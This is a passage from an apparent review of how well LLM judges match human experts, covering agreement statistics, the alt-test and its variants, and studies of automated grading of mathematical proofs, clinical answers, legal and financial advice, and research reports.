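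3. Test the null hypothesis ρf ≤ ρh − ε against the alternative ρf > ρh − ε, with a paired t-test. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the judge, which may be worth using even if it is slightly worse.
4. Do the same leaving out B, and then C. Correct the three results for multiple testing, so that on average at most 5% of the judge's wins are false.
5. The winning rate, ω, is the share of experts for whom the test rejects the null hypothesis. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

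Leaving one expert out solves the problem with majority labels, because the judge and the left-out expert are both compared with the remaining experts. To rank several judges, Calderon and colleagues use the average advantage probability, which is the average of ρf over all the experts. They prove that for labels such as pass and fail, a judge that always gives the majority verdict gets a perfect score of 1, even though it repeats the majority's mistakes.

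The size of the allowance, ε, strongly affects the result. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 when the human graders are crowdworkers, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.2 when they are experts, whose time costs the most. Suppose that, out of 100 proofs, Expert A is closer to the other two experts on 12, the judge is closer on 6, and they tie on 82. Then ρh is 0.94 and ρf is 0.88. With ε at 0.2, the judge wins (p < 0.001), even though A was closer twice as often. With ε at 0.1, it doesn't win. Passing the test with the expert allowance therefore shows only that the judge isn't much worse than an expert.

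Suppose the judge with 84% agreement grades 400 proofs in the same proportions as before, and three experts agree about every proof. Each expert beats the judge on 16% of the proofs and ties on the rest. Because 0.16 is below the ε of 0.2, the test counts the judge as defeating all three experts. The judge passes with a winning rate of 1 while missing 70% of the flawed proofs. If only 15% of the 400 proofs were flawed, a judge that accepted every proof would also pass the test. Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for unbalanced labels, and a smaller ε would also help. On hard tasks where most answers are good, the standard version with ε at 0.2 isn't safe to use without the leniency rate.

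They applied the test to ten datasets and up to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt contained no graded examples.

| Dataset | Task | Human graders | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Compare two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries of news articles | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
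| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Framing | Identify how climate articles frame the issue | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
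| CEBaB-A | Identify sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Predict a review's star rating | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

On the three datasets with expert graders, models passed in only 2 of 18 attempts, despite the more generous allowance. On the datasets graded by crowdworkers, they passed in 14 of 22. The tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to expertise alone, but it fits the general pattern that judges are better at replacing lay graders than at replacing experts.

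Calderon and colleagues added four graded examples to the prompt, which helped nearly all the models they tried it on. Two of those models then passed on SummEval, leaving MT-Bench as the only dataset on which no model passed. MT-Bench has only 120 comparisons, with about two expert labels for each, so it is hard for any judge to show a significant win.

A result for a whole dataset can hide large differences between criteria. On the skin lesions, every model passed on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support, all the models judged sensitivity well but failed on four of the ten criteria. A judge of clinical advice might be reliable on tone but not on dosage, so each criterion needs its own validation.

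### When different experts grade different answers

The alt-test compares the judge with named individuals, each of whom must grade a good number of answers. This is awkward for specialised work such as QEDBench, where a combinatorialist and an analyst never see the same proofs. Omar and colleagues, who include all three designers of the alt-test, built the AltRA-Test for such cases. It repeatedly resamples the answers, draws three human grades for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for these mixed panels with alpha for the all-human panels. The judge passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) is at most 10% higher in the mixed panels than in the all-human ones.

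This allowance shrinks as the experts agree more. If their alpha is 0.87, the mixed panels' alpha may be at most 0.013 lower. On Flickr8k, a dataset of image captions with that human alpha, the best judge brought the mixed panels to 0.85 and failed. On a version of the restaurant reviews, the human alpha was 0.72 and every judge passed, the lowest with 0.77. Both results are correct, because the standard depends on how much the human graders agree with each other. The judge that missed 70% of flawed proofs would fail this test, since the experts were nearly unanimous and its allowance would be almost zero.

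Omar and colleagues simulated graders whose accuracy they controlled. With 200 items, judges that were more accurate than the humans passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time. They also tested 18 models on real data from the 20 datasets, for a total of 201 pairings of model and dataset. The models passed in 71 pairings, or in 95 when each model used its best prompt. One dataset of photographs had independently known labels. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

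When human graders barely agree, a judge that answers at random can pass the test, so Omar and colleagues advise against using it where alpha is below 0.2. The test also needs three independent grades per answer, which QEDBench has only for the proofs its first two experts disagreed on.

### Correlation first, then kappa

Han and colleagues took a simpler approach in *Judge's Verdict*, where the task was to compare answers with a supplied correct answer. First they correlated each model's scores with the average of three human graders and set aside any model below r = 0.80. Of 54 models, 36 passed. Then they calculated Cohen's kappa between the model and each human, averaged the three values, and compared the result with the kappas among the humans:

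z = (model's average kappa − humans' average kappa) / standard deviation of the humans' kappas

Twenty-three models had z between −1 and 1, which counted as "human-like". Han and colleagues called another four, with z above 1, "super-consistent" because they agreed with the human graders more than the graders agreed with each other. The remaining nine failed at the second step. They included GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.82 but a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.80 among the humans. To explain how such gaps arise, Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45.

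The second step improves on correlation alone, but the categories are less reliable than they look. The standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of humans, so a tiny difference in agreement can produce a large z. Han and colleagues also let the human average vary with the model in the group. As a result, Bagel-34B counts as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with 0.806. The number of models in the top tier also depends on the cut-off for counting as human-like, with 18 models if z must be within 0.5 of zero and 33 if it can be within 1.96.

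It is also unclear what super-consistency means. These four models may identify the right answer more reliably than any one person does, or they may follow the obvious reading and miss subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. Han and colleagues say that their benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. The arithmetic of majority labels is a reason for caution about the first. One way to settle the question would be to have a panel of additional experts grade the disputed answers.

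### Whether experts and judges find the same answers difficult

All the measures described so far average over answers, so two judges with the same kappa may fail on different answers. If a judge had trouble with the answers that divide experts, researchers could use expert disagreement to predict where the judge is unreliable. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* with a method from psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological tests.

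They used 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from SummEval. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open models, with between 0.8 and 14 billion parameters, scored the same summaries. Cong and colleagues then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, once to the human scores and once to the models' scores. It explains the odds of a rater giving a score of c + 1 rather than c:

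log[P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − threshold for the step from c to c + 1

The fitted model gives an expected score for every rating. For a mediocre summary, the expected score might be 2 from a severe rater and 3 from a generous one. Cong and colleagues define "residual hardness" as the average distance between actual and expected scores within a group of raters. It is high when raters differ over a summary in ways that their usual severity doesn't explain.

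Human and model judges agreed moderately on which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37 between their quality estimates. They agreed much less on which were difficult to judge, with a correlation of only 0.145 in residual hardness for individual summaries on individual criteria. Weak models and crowdworkers don't explain the low agreement on difficulty, because it persisted when Cong and colleagues kept only the three experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation then rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for hardness.

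The mismatch between what models and humans found hard depended on the criterion. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median. On consistency, which requires checking a summary's claims against the article, 75% of cases were hard for the models and 51% for the humans. On coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for the humans. A simple classifier could partly predict which cases would be easy for humans but hard for models, using features such as length and the number of digits in the summary. Given one such case and one other, it would identify the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

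Residual hardness measures disagreement, not error. If all 17 models overrate a fluent summary in the same way, the statistical model records a high-quality summary, and the case looks easy. The correlation for hardness is also bound to be noisy, because with three experts each value is an average of three numbers. The study covers only small models, one prompt and news summaries, so it can't show how a frontier model would judge a proof.

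The human raters behaved predictably on many of the cases that were hard for the models. This weakens the argument for having experts check only the answers that look contentious to them and leaving the rest to the judge. A validation set therefore needs plenty of answers that experts find straightforward, including bad ones with flaws that any specialist would notice.

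## How default judges grade mathematical proofs

GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge in QEDBench, passed 38% of the university-level proofs that experts had failed. Gonzalez and colleagues took the benchmark's 272 problems from textbooks and qualifying exams in ten areas of mathematics, and reworded them so that models couldn't recognise a published exercise by its phrasing. Five models attempted every problem: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research. Seven general-purpose models and 48 specialists then graded the same proofs.

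These seven judges had more help than a strictly default judge. The prompt instructed each one to be a strict academic evaluator and included the proof and a rubric for that problem. The rubric for one algorithms problem, for example, lists the sets that a proof should define, the induction it needs and the inequality that completes it. Each judge had to reply with only a score, then justify it in response to a second prompt.

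### Errors that cancel out

Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and Llama 4 Maverick 90.2%. DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', even though its harshness rate was the highest of all the judges, at 12.3%, and its leniency rate was slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Pro's (39.6% versus 38.0%). Llama 4 Maverick's leniency rate was 74.8%.

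The table applies these rates to 1,000 proofs, of which experts would pass 677 and fail 323. For GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, the number of good proofs the judge would fail is calculated from the pass and leniency rates.

| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Total passed | Verdicts that differ from the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 123 | 59 | 741 | 182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128 | 83 | 722 | 211 |
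| Llama 4 Maverick | 242 | 17 | 902 | 259 |

DeepSeek-V3's total is only 45 too high because its 83 harsh errors offset most of its 128 lenient ones. GPT-5.2 Pro makes fewer errors of both kinds, but fewer of them cancel out, so its total is 64 too high. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same counts, ranks the judges more sensibly, with GPT-5.2 Pro at 0.56, DeepSeek-V3 at 0.50 and Llama 4 Maverick at 0.28. Llama agrees with the experts on 74% of proofs, compared with 68% for a program that passed every proof.

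Gonzalez and colleagues also had the judges grade with the undergraduate-course rubric. The results for all seven were as follows.

| Judge, with the course rubric | Agreement with experts | Leniency rate | Harshness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.7% | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.6% | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4 | 80.6% | 39.4% | 10.1% |
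| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.9% | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 76.9% | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.9% | 72.1% | 3.4% |

The top four judges are too close to rank by agreement. Experts failed roughly 440 proofs, so a leniency rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, or more if errors cluster on particular problems. Some of the judges' harsh grades may also be correct, because the experts used only the specialist rubric. If a student-level proof must derive a theorem that a specialist may cite, a judge that enforces this rule will fail proofs that the experts passed.

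### Combinatorics and complex analysis

The judges overscored proofs most in combinatorics. On the scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick's average score there was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4's average was 0.15 below the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 below.

Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that combinatorial proofs often have to construct something new, and that judges reward an argument that looks rigorous even when the construction fails. In complex analysis, many proofs follow a standard procedure, and some judges deduct marks for omitting routine steps that experts allow to go unstated.

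Both explanations are plausible, but part of the pattern would appear even if a judge treated every field alike. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had the same error rates in every field as it has overall. It would pass 61% of proofs in a field where experts pass 45%, and 85% in a field where experts pass 95%, so it would seem generous in the first field and harsh in the second. Combinatorics and complex analysis differ in this way. Experts passed only 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's combinatorics proofs and 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, whereas models did almost perfectly in complex analysis, so judges had few flawed proofs to pass by mistake. Separate leniency and harshness rates for each field would show how much of the difference comes from judges treating the fields differently.

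The complex analysis result may also depend on very few problems. The researchers could determine whether solutions were online for 214 of the 272 problems, and only six of those 214 were from complex analysis.

### Near misses and impressive notation

An average score can hide how often a judge passes flawed proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro's average was 0.830, only 0.035 above the experts', despite its 38% leniency rate. This can happen because a proof with one small isolated error scores 0.75, just below the pass mark. A judge that mistakes the error for an oversight in the explanation raises the score by only 0.15 but changes a fail to a pass. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, analysis in particular produced many proofs that fell just short of passing, such as ones that confuse pointwise with uniform convergence. The faulty proof of uniform continuity in the first section contains a closely related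 mistake.

One graph theory problem concerns the dual of a graph drawn in the plane, which has a vertex for every region of the drawing. The result holds only if the graph is connected. An expert gave 0.5 to proofs that omitted this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not among the seven main judges, gave one of them 0.9 and praised its structure without mentioning the omission.

A judge can also find the flaw in a proof and still score it too generously. In an analysis problem, GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained why a construction failed in half the cases it had to cover, then awarded 0.5 for partial progress. A score of 0.5 is still a fail, so it raises the average score without affecting the leniency rate. But when the researchers let judges write an analysis along with the verdict, the judges often identified serious flaws and still gave a passing or overly generous score.

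A proof's appearance may also influence some judges. The researchers measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematical formulas. Density correlated weakly with the scores of the two most lenient judges, Qwen 2.5 Max (r = 0.169) and Llama 4 Maverick (r = 0.157), accounting for less than 3% of the variation in each judge's scores. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had no significant correlation with density (r = −0.036), which makes it less likely that the lenient judges gave densely typeset proofs higher scores because those proofs were better.

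Two other explanations for the judges' leniency had little support. In a regression that controlled for the experts' scores, judges favoured proofs from their own model family by at most 0.033. The same judges were still too lenient when asked for a pass or fail instead of one of six scores.

### Did the rubric matter?

Switching from the specialist rubric to the course rubric barely changed how well GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts. The correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and the mean absolute error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity". They argue that a judge's built-in standard for a good proof overrides its instructions, so further progress will have to come from training rather than more detailed prompts.

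The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The experts never graded with the course rubric, so we don't know what grades a judge should have given with it, and a judge that followed it perfectly might well have matched the experts' grades less closely. The judges' grading also changed with the rubric. GPT-5.2 Pro's leniency rate fell by 3.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3's harshness rate rose from 12.3% to 16.1%. Most importantly, both rubrics describe the same problem in similar detail, so comparing them can't show how the judge would do without a rubric. Other experiments have compared judges with and without marking schemes, and the schemes helped some judges considerably.

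Other features of the setup may have made the judges look worse or better than they are. They had to give a score before writing any analysis, which probably made their grading worse, although models that reason internally before they reply may have been less affected. All the judges ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, so the results don't show how well averaging several gradings would work. GPT-5.2 Pro may have had an advantage because it drafted the rubrics, even though experts revised them. The regression on model families doesn't address this, because it tests only whether a judge favours proofs from its own model family.

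The paper's main text also does not report how often the two experts who graded each proof agreed, so readers cannot calculate the judge–expert gap. A second expert might have passed some of the "flawed" proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed, too.

### Checking every step

Judges did better on a benchmark that required a verdict on each step. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. They kept 200 solutions, totalling 1,860 steps. Human annotators, most with advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours labelling the steps and found 780 incorrect. Under their strict standard, a step was wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or cited a result without justifying it, and one wrong step made the whole solution wrong.

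Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models as verifiers, meaning judges that look for errors. They measured the share of correct solutions that each verifier accepted and the share of flawed ones that it rejected, and they report the average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, and their harmonic mean. For whole solutions, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 58.9% and a harmonic mean of 33.6%, which implies that one rate was about 98% and the other about 20%. The 20% must be the rejection rate, because the researchers also found that weak verifiers mark nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1 therefore accepted about 80% of the flawed solutions.

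GPT-5's rates were about 94% and 86%. Even if the lower one is its rejection rate, it passed only about 14% of the flawed solutions, far fewer than GPT-5.2 Pro did in QEDBench. The newer model is unlikely to be a worse judge, so the difference probably comes from the task. A flawed solution in *Hard2Verify* has more than four incorrect steps on average, and a verifier gets credit for rejecting it if it marks any step as wrong, even a correct one. In QEDBench, the only flaw may be a single missing condition. GPT-5's balanced accuracy fell from 89.7% to 70.6% when verifiers had to identify the first incorrect step, so some of its correct rejections were for the wrong reason.

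### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also compared judges directly with experts, both with and without material on the problem. The researchers planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. About a third of the errors were logical gaps, and a quarter were misapplied theorems. The resulting 48 solutions each had a grade from 0 to 7. Two experts graded them independently. Their grades matched exactly 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76.

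In the "blind" setting, the judge saw only the problem and the solution, like a default judge. In the "full" setting, it also had a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table gives averages over individual gradings for nine of the 20 models the researchers tested. Kappa is again weighted, and bias is signed and measured in points.

| Judge | Kappa, blind | Bias, blind | Kappa, full | Bias, full |
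|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (better of two settings) | 0.50 | −0.61 | 0.51 | +1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (with reasoning) | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.61 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.46 | −0.14 | 0.42 | +1.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.29 | +1.90 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | −0.60 | 0.56 | +0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (with reasoning) | 0.40 | −1.41 | 0.63 | −0.62 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | −1.00 | 0.28 | +1.94 |
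| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.37 | +1.57 | 0.47 | +1.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | +0.80 | 0.06 | +3.06 |

In the blind setting, no judge came close to the experts' kappa of 0.76. The highest kappa was 0.53, even after the researchers combined 16 gradings of each solution. The real gap may be slightly larger, because the judges' kappas measure agreement with the final grades, while the experts' kappa measures their agreement with each other.

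Without the reference solution and marking scheme, most of the judges graded too low, although automated judges are usually described as lenient. With both, most became too generous, and three of the nine agreed with the experts less. Ospanov and colleagues report that the marking scheme led small models to award most of the points on every line. Their method of making the solutions may add to this effect, because a correct solution with a planted error still reads much like the reference, and a judge that grades by similarity will overrate it. Models' own attempts usually differ from the reference much more.

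Blind judges could also be too lenient. The researchers produced 200 more proofs by having Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions from four competitions to match target grades. The model then criticised and revised its own work until the errors fitted the grade. When experts checked 50 of these proofs, their grades were within a point of the target 83% of the time. On this set, six of the eight blind judges graded too high. GPT-5's bias was +0.58, compared with −0.60 on the human-made set. A bias measured on one set of proofs therefore can't simply be subtracted to correct scores on another.

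Ospanov and colleagues also built a grader that makes a model argue for different grades. For every grade from 0 to 7, the model writes a justification, which the same model then rates for fairness. An algorithm called a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler choosing among slot machines, decides which grade to examine next. In round t, it picks the grade g with the highest value of

average rating of g + c × √(2 ln t / number of times g has come up)

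The first term favours grades with good ratings so far, and the second favours grades the algorithm has rarely examined. The constant c sets the balance between them.

The main baseline took a majority vote over 16 gradings, using the prompt from ProofGrader, a grader by Ma and colleagues. The bandit method matched the baseline's kappa of 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and raised kappa from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi-K2.5, from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers' headline gain of 26.4% is the average of these four relative improvements. Another baseline, best-of-N, used a separate scoring model to pick one of the 16 gradings. It beat the majority vote only for Gemini 3 Pro, reaching 0.50 with the best of four scoring models.

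Some of these differences could be due to chance, since there were only 48 proofs from six problems. The bandit method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't improve a default judge.

### Has the gap shrunk?

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested the newest judges in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 solutions to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both judges had a reference solution. Opus 4.7 matched the human verdict on 85.5% of the solutions (kappa 0.68) and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0% (kappa about 0.65). Failing every solution would have matched the human verdict on 71.5%. The published figures imply leniency rates of about 17% for Opus and 18% for Gemini.

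Those rates are less than half of GPT-5.2 Pro's 38% in QEDBench, but they don't show that judges have improved by that much, because competition problems differ from graduate coursework and a judge with a complete reference solution has less to work out. Grayzel found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, matched the two frontier judges at about a hundredth of the cost of Opus. In *Hard2Verify*, the same model was 6 points behind GPT-5 in balanced accuracy on whole solutions. Grayzel also cites Naik and colleagues, who found that cheap judges without a reference trailed frontier models by about 10% in accuracy. A reference solution may therefore make up for some of a weaker judge's limitations.

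On the same proofs, reasoning models came much closer to expert grading than earlier models did, but default judges were still well short of experts in the spring of 2026. In *Hard2Verify*, the share of flawed solutions passed fell from about 80% with GPT-4.1 to at most 14% with GPT-5, both released in 2025. On the 48 olympiad proofs, blind kappa rose from 0.04 with GPT-4o to 0.44 with GPT-5. Gains since then are less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, reached 0.50, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from April 2026, reached only 0.40. None of these studies tested a model released after May 2026.

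Some benchmark designers still don't rely on automated judges for proofs. *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, uses an automated judge for questions with fully specified answers, but three people who have graded graduate courses mark every answer to its 11 graduate-level proof problems.

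## Default judges in medicine, professional work and tests of AI behaviour

Experts have more room to disagree about medical or professional advice than about proofs, so even a very good judge can't agree with all of them. Published results outside mathematics vary widely. Some judges approved nearly every answer that clinicians had failed, while others matched lawyers and financiers about as well as those experts matched each other. Much of the variation seems to come from whether the judge has to decide if a whole answer is good or only if it makes one particular point.

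### Medical answers

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of an LLM judge with medical specialists. The researchers wrote 25 instructions in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and paired two models' answers to each. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, with averages of 9.6 and 15.2 years of experience, chose the better answer in each pair. The judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time. If each side of the pair won equally often, chance agreement would be 50% and the kappas only about 0.36 and 0.28. The researchers also asked narrower questions, such as which answer discussed allergens more accurately, and agreement varied by question. The judge dates from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are now mainly of historical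 interest.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger judges. It compared five models with six clinicians as graders of answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. The clinicians' grades appear to come from a related study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, which paid senior doctors about US$9 to grade each question-answer pair. Its sample had 416 pairs for grading in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, with answers from both local clinicians and models. At that rate, grading all 524 pairs once costs about $4,800.

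The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 grading criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored too leniently and GPT-5 too harshly. All three models date from 2025. GPT-5 also graded the human-made olympiad proofs too low when Ospanov and colleagues gave it no marking scheme, so an untested judge may not be lenient.

Williams and colleagues then combined judges into juries so that lenient and harsh ones would balance out. This improved agreement on only one more criterion. Averaging can correct a difference in strictness, but it can't help much when judges misjudge the same answers, so the small gain suggests that strictness was only part of the problem. Williams and colleagues also describe human assessment as inconsistent, so some of the mismatch may come from the clinicians.

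In *CLEXEVAL*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) focused on answers that a judge should fail. They made five versions of each of 40 rare disease cases, from the full case history to one with most of the important clues removed. Clinicians scored models' diagnoses and reasoning from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including diagnostic precision, use of evidence and clarity. The clinicians' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.802, where 1 means perfect agreement.

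The researchers took 142 outputs that the clinicians had scored 0.25 or lower and gave them to four judges. Each judge also received the case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or higher counted as approval.

| Judge | Valid scores | Failures approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (a medical model) | 138 | 138 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
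| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |

These judges were given the correct diagnosis, so they were informed judges rather than default ones, but even the strictest approved nearly half of the failures. In one case, a model's reasoning mentioned signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage in the first part of the intestine. The clinicians scored the diagnosis 0 and the automated judges scored it 1. Models in this study often mentioned the correct diagnosis while reasoning but left it out of the final answer. A judge that looks for the correct diagnosis anywhere in the output will approve such answers.

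The approval rates can't be applied to current frontier models, because three of the four judges have only 8 billion parameters and the fourth is a small model from 2024. HuatuoGPT-o1 also judged some of its own answers, and it favoured them. The set contains only failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The rates therefore measure how lenient a judge is, but not whether it wrongly rejects good answers.

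*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports much closer agreement between a judge and physicians. They assessed an AI system's answers to questions from patients around the time of an operation. Using the same four-category framework, the judge and the physicians agreed on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.852. These figures imply chance agreement of about 53%, so most answers probably fell into one category, but the kappa is still high. The developers built the judge around this framework, so it had far more guidance than a default judge. They attribute good results like theirs to well-structured tasks and explicit criteria, and cite a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues in which the best judge of clinical summaries reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators.

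### Legal and financial advice

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for explicit criteria. It is a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in law and finance from the data company Scale AI. The 182 professionals who wrote the tasks based them on questions from their own work or their clients, and wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each task. Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of an answer, with a weight between −10 and 10. A negative weight penalises a fault, such as discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question.

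To choose a judge, the researchers took GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. Two experts and three candidate judges marked every criterion as met or not met. The rubrics average nearly 18 criteria, so each grader made roughly 3,500 decisions. The table gives each judge's average agreement with the two experts and the experts' agreement with each other.

| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
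|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Second expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The first two judges score slightly higher than the second expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, so neither is clearly better or worse than the expert. The comparison is fair because it sets each judge against individual experts rather than their majority verdict. None of the three judges was a frontier model even when the paper appeared in November 2025. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheap.

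These judges did well because the experts had already done the hardest part of the grading. Deciding whether an answer is good tax advice requires knowing which rules apply to the client. The professional who wrote the criterion has already worked out whether Section 355 matters and how much to deduct for discussing it, so the judge only has to check whether the answer discusses it.

Splitting the grade into many decisions also limits the damage from any one mistake. Suppose a rubric has 16 criteria of equal weight, and the judge marks each one wrongly 10% of the time, independently and in either direction. A typical error in the total is then about 8 percentage points. With the same error rate, a judge that gives a single pass or fail gets one answer in ten completely wrong. But errors across criteria cancel only if they go in both directions. A judge that recognises every criterion that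 is met, but also credits 20% of those that aren't, will give 60% on average to answers that deserve 50%. Adding more criteria won't reduce that bias.

PRBench takes much of its method from HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues published in 2025. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, in rubrics written by physicians. Akyürek and colleagues note that macro F1 scores are higher for PRBench than for HealthBench, both between judge and expert and between experts.

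The PRBench result applies to individual criteria, so it doesn't show that the judge can grade legal advice as well as a lawyer. The experts and the judge use the same list of criteria, so they will all miss anything it omits, as in Tallam's example of the missing deadline. The rubrics are fairly reliable. Independent experts who reviewed them agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which leaves about one disputed criterion per task. The researchers also pooled the grades for both models' answers before calculating agreement. If o4-mini were slightly generous to GPT-5, which is also from OpenAI, and slightly harsh to Claude, the pooled kappa might hardly change. Such a bias would matter because GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro took the top places on the benchmark.

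### Research reports and the effect of expert disagreement

If an answer typically meets half of its criteria, a kappa of 0.589 between two experts means they disagree on about one criterion in five. A judge that matches this level of agreement performs at expert level, but partly because the experts' own agreement is modest.

This effect is stronger in *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had an automated pipeline develop 40 research ideas about language models, run small experiments and write up the results. GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, then chose the better report in each pair it was shown. To test this judge, the researchers recruited 50 people online, all with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people assigned to each pair. They used the same criteria as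 the judge and did not know which method had produced the ideas.

As a judge, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It matched the expert majority on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 follows the expert consensus more closely than a typical individual expert does.

That may be true, but 58% agreement between experts is a very low standard. A judge that tossed a coin would agree with the experts 50% of the time, only 8 points less often than they agreed with each other. If the experts had agreed with each other 90% of the time, the judge's 68% would have been a clear failure.

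A simple model shows how little ten pairs can establish. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.58 gives p = 0.7. A judge that picks the better report with probability q agrees with one of these experts with probability

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

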